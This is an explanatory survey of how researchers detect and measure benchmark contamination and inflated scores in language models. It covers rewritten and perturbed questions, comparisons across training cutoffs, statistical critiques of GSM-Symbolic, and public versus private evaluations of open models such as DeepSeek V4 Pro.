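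When GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions, the estimates of inflation were smaller, including 8 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, 8 for Llama 3 70B on ARC, and 3 to 4 for three models on HellaSwag. None of the reference models had trouble with reworded questions. On GSM1k, Mistral 7B had dropped by only 1 to 3 points. Both methods indicate that scores are inflated, but the estimated amount evidently depends on who writes the new questions and what the model is compared with.

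ConStat measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If exposure had raised every model's score by five points, the curve would include those five points and the estimate for each model would be zero. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that relative measurements are enough to choose between models.

### The 15-point drop on MMLU-CF

In *A Careful Examination*, people wrote new problems to match old ones. *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead collected multiple-choice questions from the web to build a replacement for MMLU meant to be both harder and free of contamination. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. Because the new test was meant to be harder, the difference of almost 15 points may partly reflect difficulty rather than inflation in GPT-4o's MMLU score.

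The way the team built the benchmark rules out that reading. They extracted 2.7 million questions from more than 3,000 websites, cleaned the set, and had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of the remaining questions from 0 to 9. They then sampled questions mostly around level 6, because nearly a third of MMLU's questions were below level 4. After three language models had checked the sample for quality, the team reworded each question, shuffled its answer options and, half the time, replaced one option with "None of the other choices". They measured scores at each stage.

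| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% | 71.4% | 68.1% |
| New questions, unchanged | 79.8% | 65.3% | 63.8% |
| Reworded | 78.6% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| Reworded and shuffled | 77.9% | 62.8% | 61.8% |
| Reworded, shuffled and with replaced options | 73.4% | 58.2% | 57.1% |

More than half of GPT-4o's drop, 8.2 points, occurred before the team changed any wording. That part could be due to harder questions, exposure to MMLU, or both. Replacing options with "None of the other choices" accounted for another 4.5 points. This change makes a question harder for anyone, because the new option is correct only if every other option is wrong. Rewording the questions and shuffling the options lowered the score by 1.9 points, and these two changes should affect only a model that has memorized the question.

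Those 1.9 points do not measure the inflation on MMLU either, since they concern the new questions. They suggest that the models had been trained on some of the new questions, which is plausible because these came from public websites. The name "contamination-free" is therefore too strong. A model may well have been trained on the original of a reworded question, and the earlier experiments showed that rewording does not always remove the benefit of exposure.

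Comparing models with each other, as ConStat does, is more informative. All nine open models with more than 50 billion parameters scored 13 to 19 points lower on MMLU-CF than on MMLU, so most of the drop is common to all of them. But Qwen2 72B and Llama 3 70B both scored about 82% on MMLU, while on MMLU-CF they scored 63.7% and 68.9%. This could be because Qwen2 had more exposure to MMLU or more practice with its style of question. Difficulty alone is a less likely explanation, because both models answered the same questions.

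To allow a better check in future, Zhao and colleagues published 10,000 of the questions and kept another 10,000 of similar difficulty secret. At first, almost every model's scores on the two halves were within a point of each other. If a later model does clearly better on the public half, exposure to those questions is the obvious explanation, because the halves are about equally difficult.

### Questions from before and after a cutoff

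Contests and websites regularly publish new questions, so researchers don't have to write their own. They can compare a model's score on questions published before its training cutoff with its score on later ones from the same source. In an early comparison, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) examined GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on problems from Codeforces and from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Among problems published before the models' September 2021 cutoff, the models did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub, but there was no significant association among later problems.

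This is stronger evidence than a fall in the average score. If popular problems were simply easier, the models should have done better on the popular ones after the cutoff too. But the later sample was small, with only 73 problems from Project Euler, and recent problems had less time to spread on GitHub.

Several benchmarks now collect new questions continually. LiveCodeBench takes programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Some models, including one from DeepSeek, scored lower on problems published after their training cutoff. LiveBench draws on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. MathArena tests models on new mathematics contests, including each year's AIME.

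Later questions may also be harder or easier than earlier ones. Comparing two models with different training cutoffs can help separate this difference in difficulty from the effect of exposure, as in the following invented example.

| Problems published | Model A (cutoff September 2023) | Model B (cutoff March 2024) | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to March 2024 | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
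| April to September 2024 | 35% | 45% | 10 points |

Model A could not have seen any of these problems, so its 5-point drop suggests that the later ones are harder. Model B, which could have seen the earlier ones, dropped 15 points. The extra 10 points are an estimate of how much its score on the earlier problems was inflated, provided that harder problems affect both models equally.

The estimate also assumes that the stated cutoffs are right. A developer may announce the cutoff for pretraining and then fine-tune the model on newer material. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* suggests that GPT-3.5 Turbo may have trained on some problems from after its stated cutoff. Such training raises the score on supposedly unseen problems and makes the drop look smaller. Even if the stated cutoff is right, the drop is unlikely to be sharp, because a problem published a week earlier has had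 little time to appear in forum posts and solution write-ups.

A new problem may also need the same algorithm as one in the training data, as Spiesberger and colleagues found for many existing CodeForces problems. Training on similar problems raises scores both before and after the cutoff, so a comparison by date measures only the advantage of having seen a particular problem.

The yearly AIME is also very short, with only 30 problems across its two papers. If a model's true success rate is 60% in both years, its scores can differ by 25 points just because of which problems appear. Running the model many times on each problem averages out the variation between its attempts, but the sample is still only 30 problems. One year's AIME can therefore show how well a model does on recent problems, but comparing it with the previous year's is a poor way to measure inflation.

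### What a drop after the cutoff shows

Even a large comparison by date can give opposite answers depending on how researchers turn the same material into questions. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers that had appeared online over 26 months. They had OpenAI's o4-mini turn theorems from these papers into 1,643 questions, each with a single answer and at least five steps of reasoning. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 answered them without web access. These are the results for physics:

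| Model | Stated cutoff | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 31.3% | 36.2% | +4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | 21.1% | 22.7% | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 15.1% | 15.5% | +0.4 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | 36.8% | 40.5% | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | 21.8% | 26.2% | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | 21.6% | 26.7% | +5.1 |
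| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | 14.3% | 16.8% | +2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 33.3% | 39.2% | +5.9 |

Every model did better on questions from papers it could not have seen, by an average of 2.2 points across both subjects. Zhang, Dev and colleagues call this a puzzle and suggest that newer papers may contain more trivial results, which lead to easier questions. If so, changes in the difficulty of questions from one source can move scores by as much as the drops that other researchers attribute to contamination.

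They then made a different kind of question from the same papers by blanking out five terms in each abstract. Scores on these questions tended to fall after the cutoff. In a set of papers from an earlier study, scores fell by 3.8 points for GPT-4o mini, 5.3 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In their own sample of 400 papers, scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.3 points for three newer models, which could be due to chance with about 2,000 blanks.

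Zhang, Dev and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same program still solved them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored lower on problems from after their training cutoffs, but the drop was no longer clear on the rewritten versions. They conclude that such a drop is an unreliable sign of contamination. But the result also supports contamination as the cause of the original drop. If the later problems had been harder, they should have stayed harder after rewriting, whereas a model that relied on remembered wording would lose its advantage on the earlier ones.

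Rewriting had less effect on multiple-choice questions about dated news events, where it reduced GPT-4o mini's drop only from 7.6 to 5.0 points. A model trained on text about an event can still use that information when the question is reworded, so rewriting removes less of the advantage.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues traced a model's answers to their sources using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected a given output. They chose 40 papers from the training data of an OLMo 2 model and ranked them by influence among 10,000 documents. The source paper ranked first 78% of the time for questions with blanked-out terms, but only 18% of the time for questions written by o4-mini. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since an abstract with five missing terms is nearly a copy of part of the paper.

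A model can thus have trained on a paper and still show no drop on reworded questions about it. A flat score across the cutoff suggests that the model gained little on those questions from having seen their sources, but it does not show that the training data were clean.

### Tests generated from new papers

Contests supply a limited number of questions, and hiring people to write new ones is expensive. Liang, Yu and colleagues automate the whole process in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (AAAI 2026). Their system, ArxivRoll, generates a new test from recent research papers every six months. The team uses each test once, keeping it secret until the evaluation and then publishing it so that others can reproduce the results.

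A program makes three kinds of multiple-choice question from a passage: putting shuffled sentences in order, fitting missing sentences into gaps, and picking the sentence that comes next. When Liang and colleagues generated the test 32 times from the same papers, the standard deviation of Llama 3 8B's scores was less than one point.

To measure how much public benchmarks overstate a model's ability, they compare its public and private scores in the same field. For one pair of tests, the measure is

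2 × (public − private) / (public + private),

which is the difference divided by the average of the two scores. A model with 80% on a public benchmark and 30% on the new test gets 2 × 50 / 110, or 0.91. Liang and colleagues read such values as a degree of overestimation. But nothing in the formula corrects for difficulty, and putting sentences of a physics paper in order is a very different task from answering a physics question. A model could get 0.91 without having seen either test.

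The scores also depend heavily on answer format. Each model had to answer within 50 tokens, and a program checked for an exact match. On the ordering questions, where guessing among four options should give 25%, Qwen3 14B scored about 5% while the smaller Qwen3 8B scored about 30%. Phi-4-Reasoning, which works through a problem before answering, scored 1% to 3%. The low-scoring models probably ran out of tokens or answered in the wrong format. Qwen2.5 72B, which had the highest overestimation value in the study (1.41), also scored below chance on the ordering questions, so its value is weak evidence of contamination. A version of the measure that uses ranks instead of scores orders the models quite differently.

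Among the commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 31% and 58% on the ordering questions, depending on the field, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 35% and 60%. Each score has a standard error of about 7 points. The test was also less fresh for these models than intended. Its label, 2024b, indicates the second half of 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash has a stated training cutoff of January 2025, so it could have trained on many of the papers.

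### The cost of constant renewal

GSM1k cost about $180,000 in payments to writers, reviewers and test-takers, or roughly $150 for each problem in the final set. The team discarded more than two in five of the problems written, even though they were arithmetic problems that the writers could solve themselves. Expert questions cost more to write and check. Automatic generation avoids this expense, but the results of ArxivRoll show that a test made this way can easily measure something other than what was intended.

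All the models must also be run again on every new edition, and Zhao and colleagues give high evaluation costs as the main drawback of LiveBench. Without those runs, a score of 75% on this year's questions cannot be compared with 70% on last year's. A few older models could be run on both editions as reference points, much as in ConStat, but companies withdraw old models. When Zhang, Dev and colleagues wanted to repeat the LiveCodeBench comparison, the developers had already retired two of the four models that originally showed a drop.

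## Altered versions of known questions

Researchers can change one thing about a benchmark item and check whether the model still answers correctly, which takes less work than writing new questions. Because the rest of the item stays the same, the altered version should be closer in difficulty to the original than a newly written question would be. A lower score can mean different things depending on what was changed.

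### One problem, seven changes

The table alters the problem about Janet's ducks (16 eggs, three eaten, four baked, the rest sold at $2 each, $18 in all).

| What changes | Altered problem | Answer | What a lower score could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | From 16 eggs a day, Janet keeps three for breakfast and four for baking. What do the others bring in at $2 apiece? | $18 | The model relied on the exact text, or the new text is less clear |
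| Names | Omar's geese lay the eggs | $18 | The model relied on familiar names |
| Numbers | 23 eggs, five eaten, six baked, $3 each | $36 | The model had memorised the answer, or finds larger numbers harder |
| Answer order | In a multiple-choice version, $18 moves from B to D | D | The model had memorised the letter, or favours certain positions |
| Irrelevant clause | Two of the eggs she sells are smaller than average | $18 | The model uses every number it sees, or reasonably assumes that the clause matters |
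| Condition that defeats the old method | Buyers pay $2 for each of the first five eggs and $1 for each further egg | $14 | The model repeated a familiar solution, or found the extra step hard |
| Basic convention | All numbers are in base 8, so "16" means fourteen | $16 in base 8, or fourteen dollars | The model's method works only in base 10, or the conversion adds work |

Almost every row can be explained without exposure to the questions. A stable score is also ambiguous, because some deliberately contaminated models kept their advantage when researchers reworded the questions.

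### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made changes of the last kind to 11 tasks. They asked models to run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. For each task they added a simple check that the model had understood the new rule. In the arithmetic task, for example, they asked for the next whole number in the given base. These are GPT-4's results on two-digit addition when it reasoned step by step:

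| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the base | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Correct sums, no examples | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| Correct sums, 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88% | 99.9% | 87% | 89% |

When the rules were changed, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 74% to 25% on running programs and from 88% to 54% on chess, where guessing gives 50%. The other three models also generally did worse under the new rules.

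GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rare. Difficulty doesn't easily explain this, which suggests that practice in training matters. Wu and colleagues do concede that the new tasks can be harder, since base 11 has an extra digit and sums in base 9 are longer on average. The worked examples closed most of the gap, so GPT-4 could largely do the task but failed to apply the method without help. Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum. Models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do better than others under the new ones.

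### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of this kind, makes smaller changes. It turns 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and fills in each template 50 times. Some harder versions add one or two conditions, and other versions add an irrelevant clause. In one problem with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table gives results for four of the 25 models.

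| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names in the questions left most scores close to the original, while changing the numbers lowered them. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation and hypothesised that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

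Critics soon argued that the new numbers were harder. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov examined a template about counting toys. The original total was 62, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500, so it cannot produce the original problem. They estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by 4.5 points through addition errors. The model's total drop on the benchmark was 5.9 points. However, this estimate covers only one template and is weak evidence about the other 99.

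The sample of original questions is also small. A score of 88% on 100 questions is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80% to 93%. Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately and found that only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the altered problems, and one did significantly better. Two of these four, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, have the same published scores on the altered problems as their instruction-tuned versions, down to the decimal, which looks like a copying error.

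In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that anyone who truly understands a problem will solve it every time, whatever the names, so it is wrong to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed on a renamed version of a problem it had solved. These failures suggest that the model is unreliable, but they don't show that it had seen the original problem, because an unreliable model would be inconsistent on new problems too.

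Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, so it compares a problem with its own variants. They found a significant change in performance for 8 of the 20 models, not including Gemma 7B. They also confirmed that the altered problems have larger numbers overall. After they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

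A drop can be real without being statistically significant, especially when the test has only 100 original questions. When Ivanova and colleagues analysed groups of seven unrelated models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline. But a decline of a few points in small models, partly caused by larger numbers in the altered questions, is much smaller than the original paper led many readers to believe.

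### Did the drops shrink?

The drop in scores from new names and numbers was already small in 2024, so it had little room to shrink. GPT-4o lost 0.1 points, and o1-mini gained 1.5. Irrelevant clauses, however, lowered every model's score by far more than chance could explain.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) repeated that test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original questions, so Opus wrote new distracting clauses for 945 problems. The initial results closely matched the 2024 drop. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then checked whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. One rejected clause stated that three of a basketball player's baskets were "later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which plausibly changes the total. On the 117 that passed, the drops were 0 to 2 points, and none was distinguishable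 from zero.

Much of the original effect was probably due to ambiguous questions from the start. The version of GPT-4o that had dropped by 32 points in 2024 was tested again, and its drop also vanished on the filtered problems. In the question about Oliver's kiwis, for example, a reader may well wonder why the problem mentions the small ones. The post instead presents the lack of a drop as a sign that the 2024 findings no longer describe leading models.

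A language model selected the clauses, so the filter may have kept those that language models find easy to ignore. When a second model, Opus, did the filtering, it kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. With 117 problems, however, the test could easily miss a drop of a few points.

Altered questions are more demanding when the original method no longer works. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) alters 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. The simple version keeps the solution method, while the hard version makes it fail, although the text looks much the same. On the hard versions, accuracy fell by about 16 points for the reasoning model o1-mini and about 13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, another reasoning model. Some models applied the familiar method without checking that it still worked.

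*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that the hard changes also make the problems more complex, so the drop cannot be attributed to memorised methods alone. Comparing errors is more informative than comparing scores. A model that answers $18 to the version of Janet's problem with two egg prices has probably followed the old solution, whereas an answer of $13 looks like an ordinary mistake. Both reasoning models are about two years old, and current ones may do better.

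### An audit of MMLU with three methods

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, combined rewording with two other methods in a March 2026 study of six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B:

- They searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word runs appeared in the top results together with the correct answer. This flagged 13.8% of the questions.
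- GPT-4o rewrote 100 other MMLU questions, once in new words and once with the key people or things described indirectly. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% and 54.5%, respectively.
- They hid a wrong answer option or a word of the question and asked the models to restore it. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the 513 questions as memorised, counting a match of half the words in the option or an exact match of the missing word.

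The 72.5% is the least reliable of these figures. A model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, but the study's chance rate of 0.002% assumes a random pick from the whole vocabulary. Wrong options can be predictable as well. If three options are "I only", "II only" and "both I and II", the fourth is likely to be "neither". The models restored the exact text of a hidden option only 14% of the time. The study did not run the same test on newly written questions, which would have shown how much of the models' success came from guessing.

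The rewording results have problems too. An indirect description adds a step, since the model must first work out who or what the question is about. The study's two results tables are also inconsistent, with an average drop of 7.0 points by model but 11.5 points by subject, although both should describe the same answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely above guessing, when it normally gets about 90% on MMLU. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to a special kind of "distributed memorization". It seems more likely that the scoring program misread R1's long answers, which could also explain why R1 had the most partial matches of any model and no exact ones.

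The study also estimates that contamination raised scores by 3 to 5 points, depending on the category. This estimate is accuracy multiplied by the share of flagged questions and by 0.4, so the size of the effect is an assumption. The methods also agree less well than the study claims. Science and mathematics had the most web overlap and the humanities the least, yet rewording lowered accuracy by 5 points in mathematics and 20 in ethics. Because the search and the rewording used different questions, nobody can check whether the flagged questions were the ones on which accuracy fell.

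### Random rewards and MATH-500

In a 2025 dispute, an altered question helped to explain a puzzling result. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test, rose by about 29 points when they rewarded correct answers and by about 21 when they gave rewards at random. Random rewards did not produce such gains in Llama or OLMo models.

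Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model already had. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu, Zhihao Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that this was memory of the test. They gave the Qwen model only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It completed the rest word for word in 55% of cases and answered 54% of the problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 4% and 2%. On a benchmark published after the Qwen model's release, the Qwen model's completion rate fell to zero.

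Combining random numbers and operations into long calculations produced arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved the model, but random rewards did not.

Shao and colleagues had a different explanation. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing Python code, even when it cannot run the code, and its answers are more accurate when they include code. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. The researchers attributed this rise to clipping, which limits how far each update can move the model. The effects of random rewards should cancel out on average, but clipping biases the updates towards answers that the model was already likely to give.

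The completion test is strong evidence that the model had seen MATH-500, but weaker evidence about what caused the 21-point gain. The result of the clean test fits both explanations, because that test consists of bare calculations, where a habit of writing code may help less than it does on competition problems. Training the model with random rewards and testing it on new competition problems of the same difficulty would better distinguish the two explanations. Either way, a gain on MATH-500 by this model is poor evidence that a training method teaches mathematics.

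### Estimating the clean score

An auditor can also alter how the model processes a question while leaving the question itself unchanged. Chai and colleagues propose a method for this, DeconIEP, in the same paper that describes their deliberately contaminated models. The method tries to recover the score that a model would have had without exposure to the benchmark.

DeconIEP leaves the text alone and adds a small change δ to the embedding of each token, at most 0.001 per number in the main experiments. A small separate network chooses the change for each question. The auditor trains this network on 400 other questions from the benchmark, to minimise

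KL( contaminated model on *e* + δ ‖ reference model on *e* ),

where *e* is the question's embedding and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. The reference is a less contaminated relative of the model, usually the version from before fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on questions that the contaminated models had seen three times.

| Model and benchmark | Clean model | Contaminated model | After DeconIEP |
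|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 47% | 99% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 58% | 92% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA | 29% | 98% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 45% | 89% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA | 56% | 98% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 67% | 91% | 79% |

DeconIEP always brought the score closer to the clean one, but the remaining error ranged from less than 1 point to 25. A simpler remedy, having another model rewrite the questions, removed at most 4 points of inflation in these six cases. Switching off the neurons that seem to carry the memorised answers often overcorrected, and lowered Qwen2.5's MMLU score to 42%. It also lowered the models' scores on a benchmark they had not seen by 6 to 26 points, compared with 1 to 4 for DeconIEP.

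A larger change to the embeddings removes more inflation but does more damage. With a limit of 0.003, Llama 3's error on MMLU fell from about 17 points to 3, but its score on the unseen benchmark dropped by 7 points instead of 4. Chai and colleagues could see this because they had trained a clean model for comparison. An auditor without one would not know which limit gives the right score.

If fine-tuning really improved a model, pulling its answers back towards the earlier version used as the reference could remove the improvement along with the inflation. The experiments hardly test this, because the clean models had received only general instruction tuning. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. It still worked when up to 30% of the benchmark had leaked to the reference model, but it offers little help if the test entered the data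 during pretraining, because the earlier version would then have been trained on it too.

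## Public and private test scores of released models

If exposure inflates scores on public benchmarks, models should do better on them than on comparable private tests, whose items are unpublished. Anyone who can run both tests can make this comparison without the model's weights. Researchers have mostly used it to compare closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, with open models, whose weights anyone can download. But the public and private tests in these comparisons usually cover different skills, unlike GSM8K and GSM1k.

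### How many months open models are behind

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, compares the two groups on 17 benchmarks, nine of them public and eight private. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The method converts scores into months as follows:

1. The analysts set a series of threshold scores for each benchmark, usually at every 5 percentage points.
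2. For each threshold, they find the first closed model and the first open model to reach it. The time between the two release dates is the lag.
3. They record the lag at the open model's release date. If the same two models were first at several thresholds on a benchmark, the pair counts only once.
4. They plot the resulting 110 or so data points over time and fit one smooth curve for public tests and another for private ones.

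For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to reach several thresholds. DeepSeek R1, an open model, reached some of them 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. The comparison excludes thresholds that no open model has reached yet, so the result shows how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones.

The analysts suspect that developers of open models filter out benchmark data incompletely, train for the tests, or both. Measuring the lag in months helps here, because a harder test delays both open and closed models. But several weaknesses in the data could lengthen the measured lag on private tests. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private items away from the developers, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. Some benchmarks have no result for the open model that would have reached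 a threshold first. The analysts had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which data points to reject for this reason, and overruled it in some cases. Benchmarks also tend to cover more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a threshold early by luck.

Three or four of the eight "private" tests are not fully private. When closed models are tested on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of abstract puzzles, the items pass through the developers' services. OpenAI has access to most of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the analysis counts as two benchmarks. A leak would raise the closed models' scores and make open models look further behind than they are.

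Many of the public scores come from the models' developers. Only three of the nine public benchmarks had a single independent evaluator that ran every model under the same conditions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, every score that made an open model the first to reach a threshold was self-reported or came from another public source. Part of the gap between public and private scores may therefore reflect differences between developers' measurements and independent ones.

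Other estimates of the lag vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the lag on its own cybersecurity evaluations was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The LessWrong analysis found that the lag had grown since January 2025. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single figure for the lag hides differences between capabilities, which may be why these estimates disagree.

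### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the open Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with closed models released two months earlier, but CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table shows seven of the nine benchmarks.

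| Benchmark | Items | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | Public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
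| FrontierScience (expert science) | Public | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | Public | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, but 16 behind on PortBench and 17 behind on ARC-AGI-2. One would expect this pattern if exposure to the public tasks had inflated its SWE-bench Verified score.

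CAISI combined the scores with item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))).

CAISI estimates all the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

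Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that three tests account for the large gap CAISI found between V4 and the leading models. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 and estimated the rest, it scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard, and PortBench is its own private test. Brand and Lambert also criticise the simple software CAISI ran the models in. Developers train models to work inside more elaborate coding tools, so CAISI may have underestimated what the models can do. Brand thinks the true gap is smaller than Lambert thinks it is.

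Outsiders cannot check PortBench for faulty tasks or for tasks that happen to suit certain models. CAISI has published a short description of the benchmark and promised a longer one. It states that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which answers the suspicion that it picked tests on which V4 did badly, but PortBench could still be flawed. Faulty hosting is a less likely explanation, because CAISI ran the model on servers it controlled, with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond.

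### Explanations other than contamination

GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, did about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro on both SWE-bench and PortBench. If exposure to SWE-bench had inflated V4's score there much more than GPT-5.4 mini's, V4 should have done clearly worse than GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench, but it scored 3 points higher. ConStat uses the same reasoning, but this comparison has only one reference model, whose own SWE-bench score could be inflated by a similar amount.

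A simpler explanation is that SWE-bench Verified no longer separates these models well. The four models in the table are within 8 points of each other on it, but 37 points apart on PortBench. If so, V4 would be close to the leaders on the public test and far behind on the private one even without contamination. However, contamination common to all the models could have made their SWE-bench scores more similar, and OpenAI has retired that benchmark partly because models had been exposed to it. The mathematics scores are so close to 100% that they leave little room for any gap.

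V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 11 points more on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, but this difference is also statistically uncertain. Its standard error is roughly 7 or 8 points if the scores are independent, based on the standard errors that CAISI published for V4 and similar models.

CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, yet V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on it, almost as much as on the two unpublished tests. DeepSeek's report included none of the three. Developers may put more effort into the skills that their chosen benchmarks measure, or report the benchmarks on which their model does well. Either would produce a gap between reported and unreported tests, whether or not the test items were public.

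CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows a similar contrast for another open Chinese model, which scored 75% on the public SWE-bench Verified and 42% on the private PortBench. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87% and 61% on the same tests. But Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and lost to it by 17 on the private one. The two tests evidently measure different abilities, so a model's lower rank on PortBench is weak evidence that its developer trained on SWE-bench.

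### Kimi K3's cybersecurity scores

In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested another open Chinese model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cybersecurity. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, in which models try to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best US models averaged 76%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the most capable US models completed 28.5.

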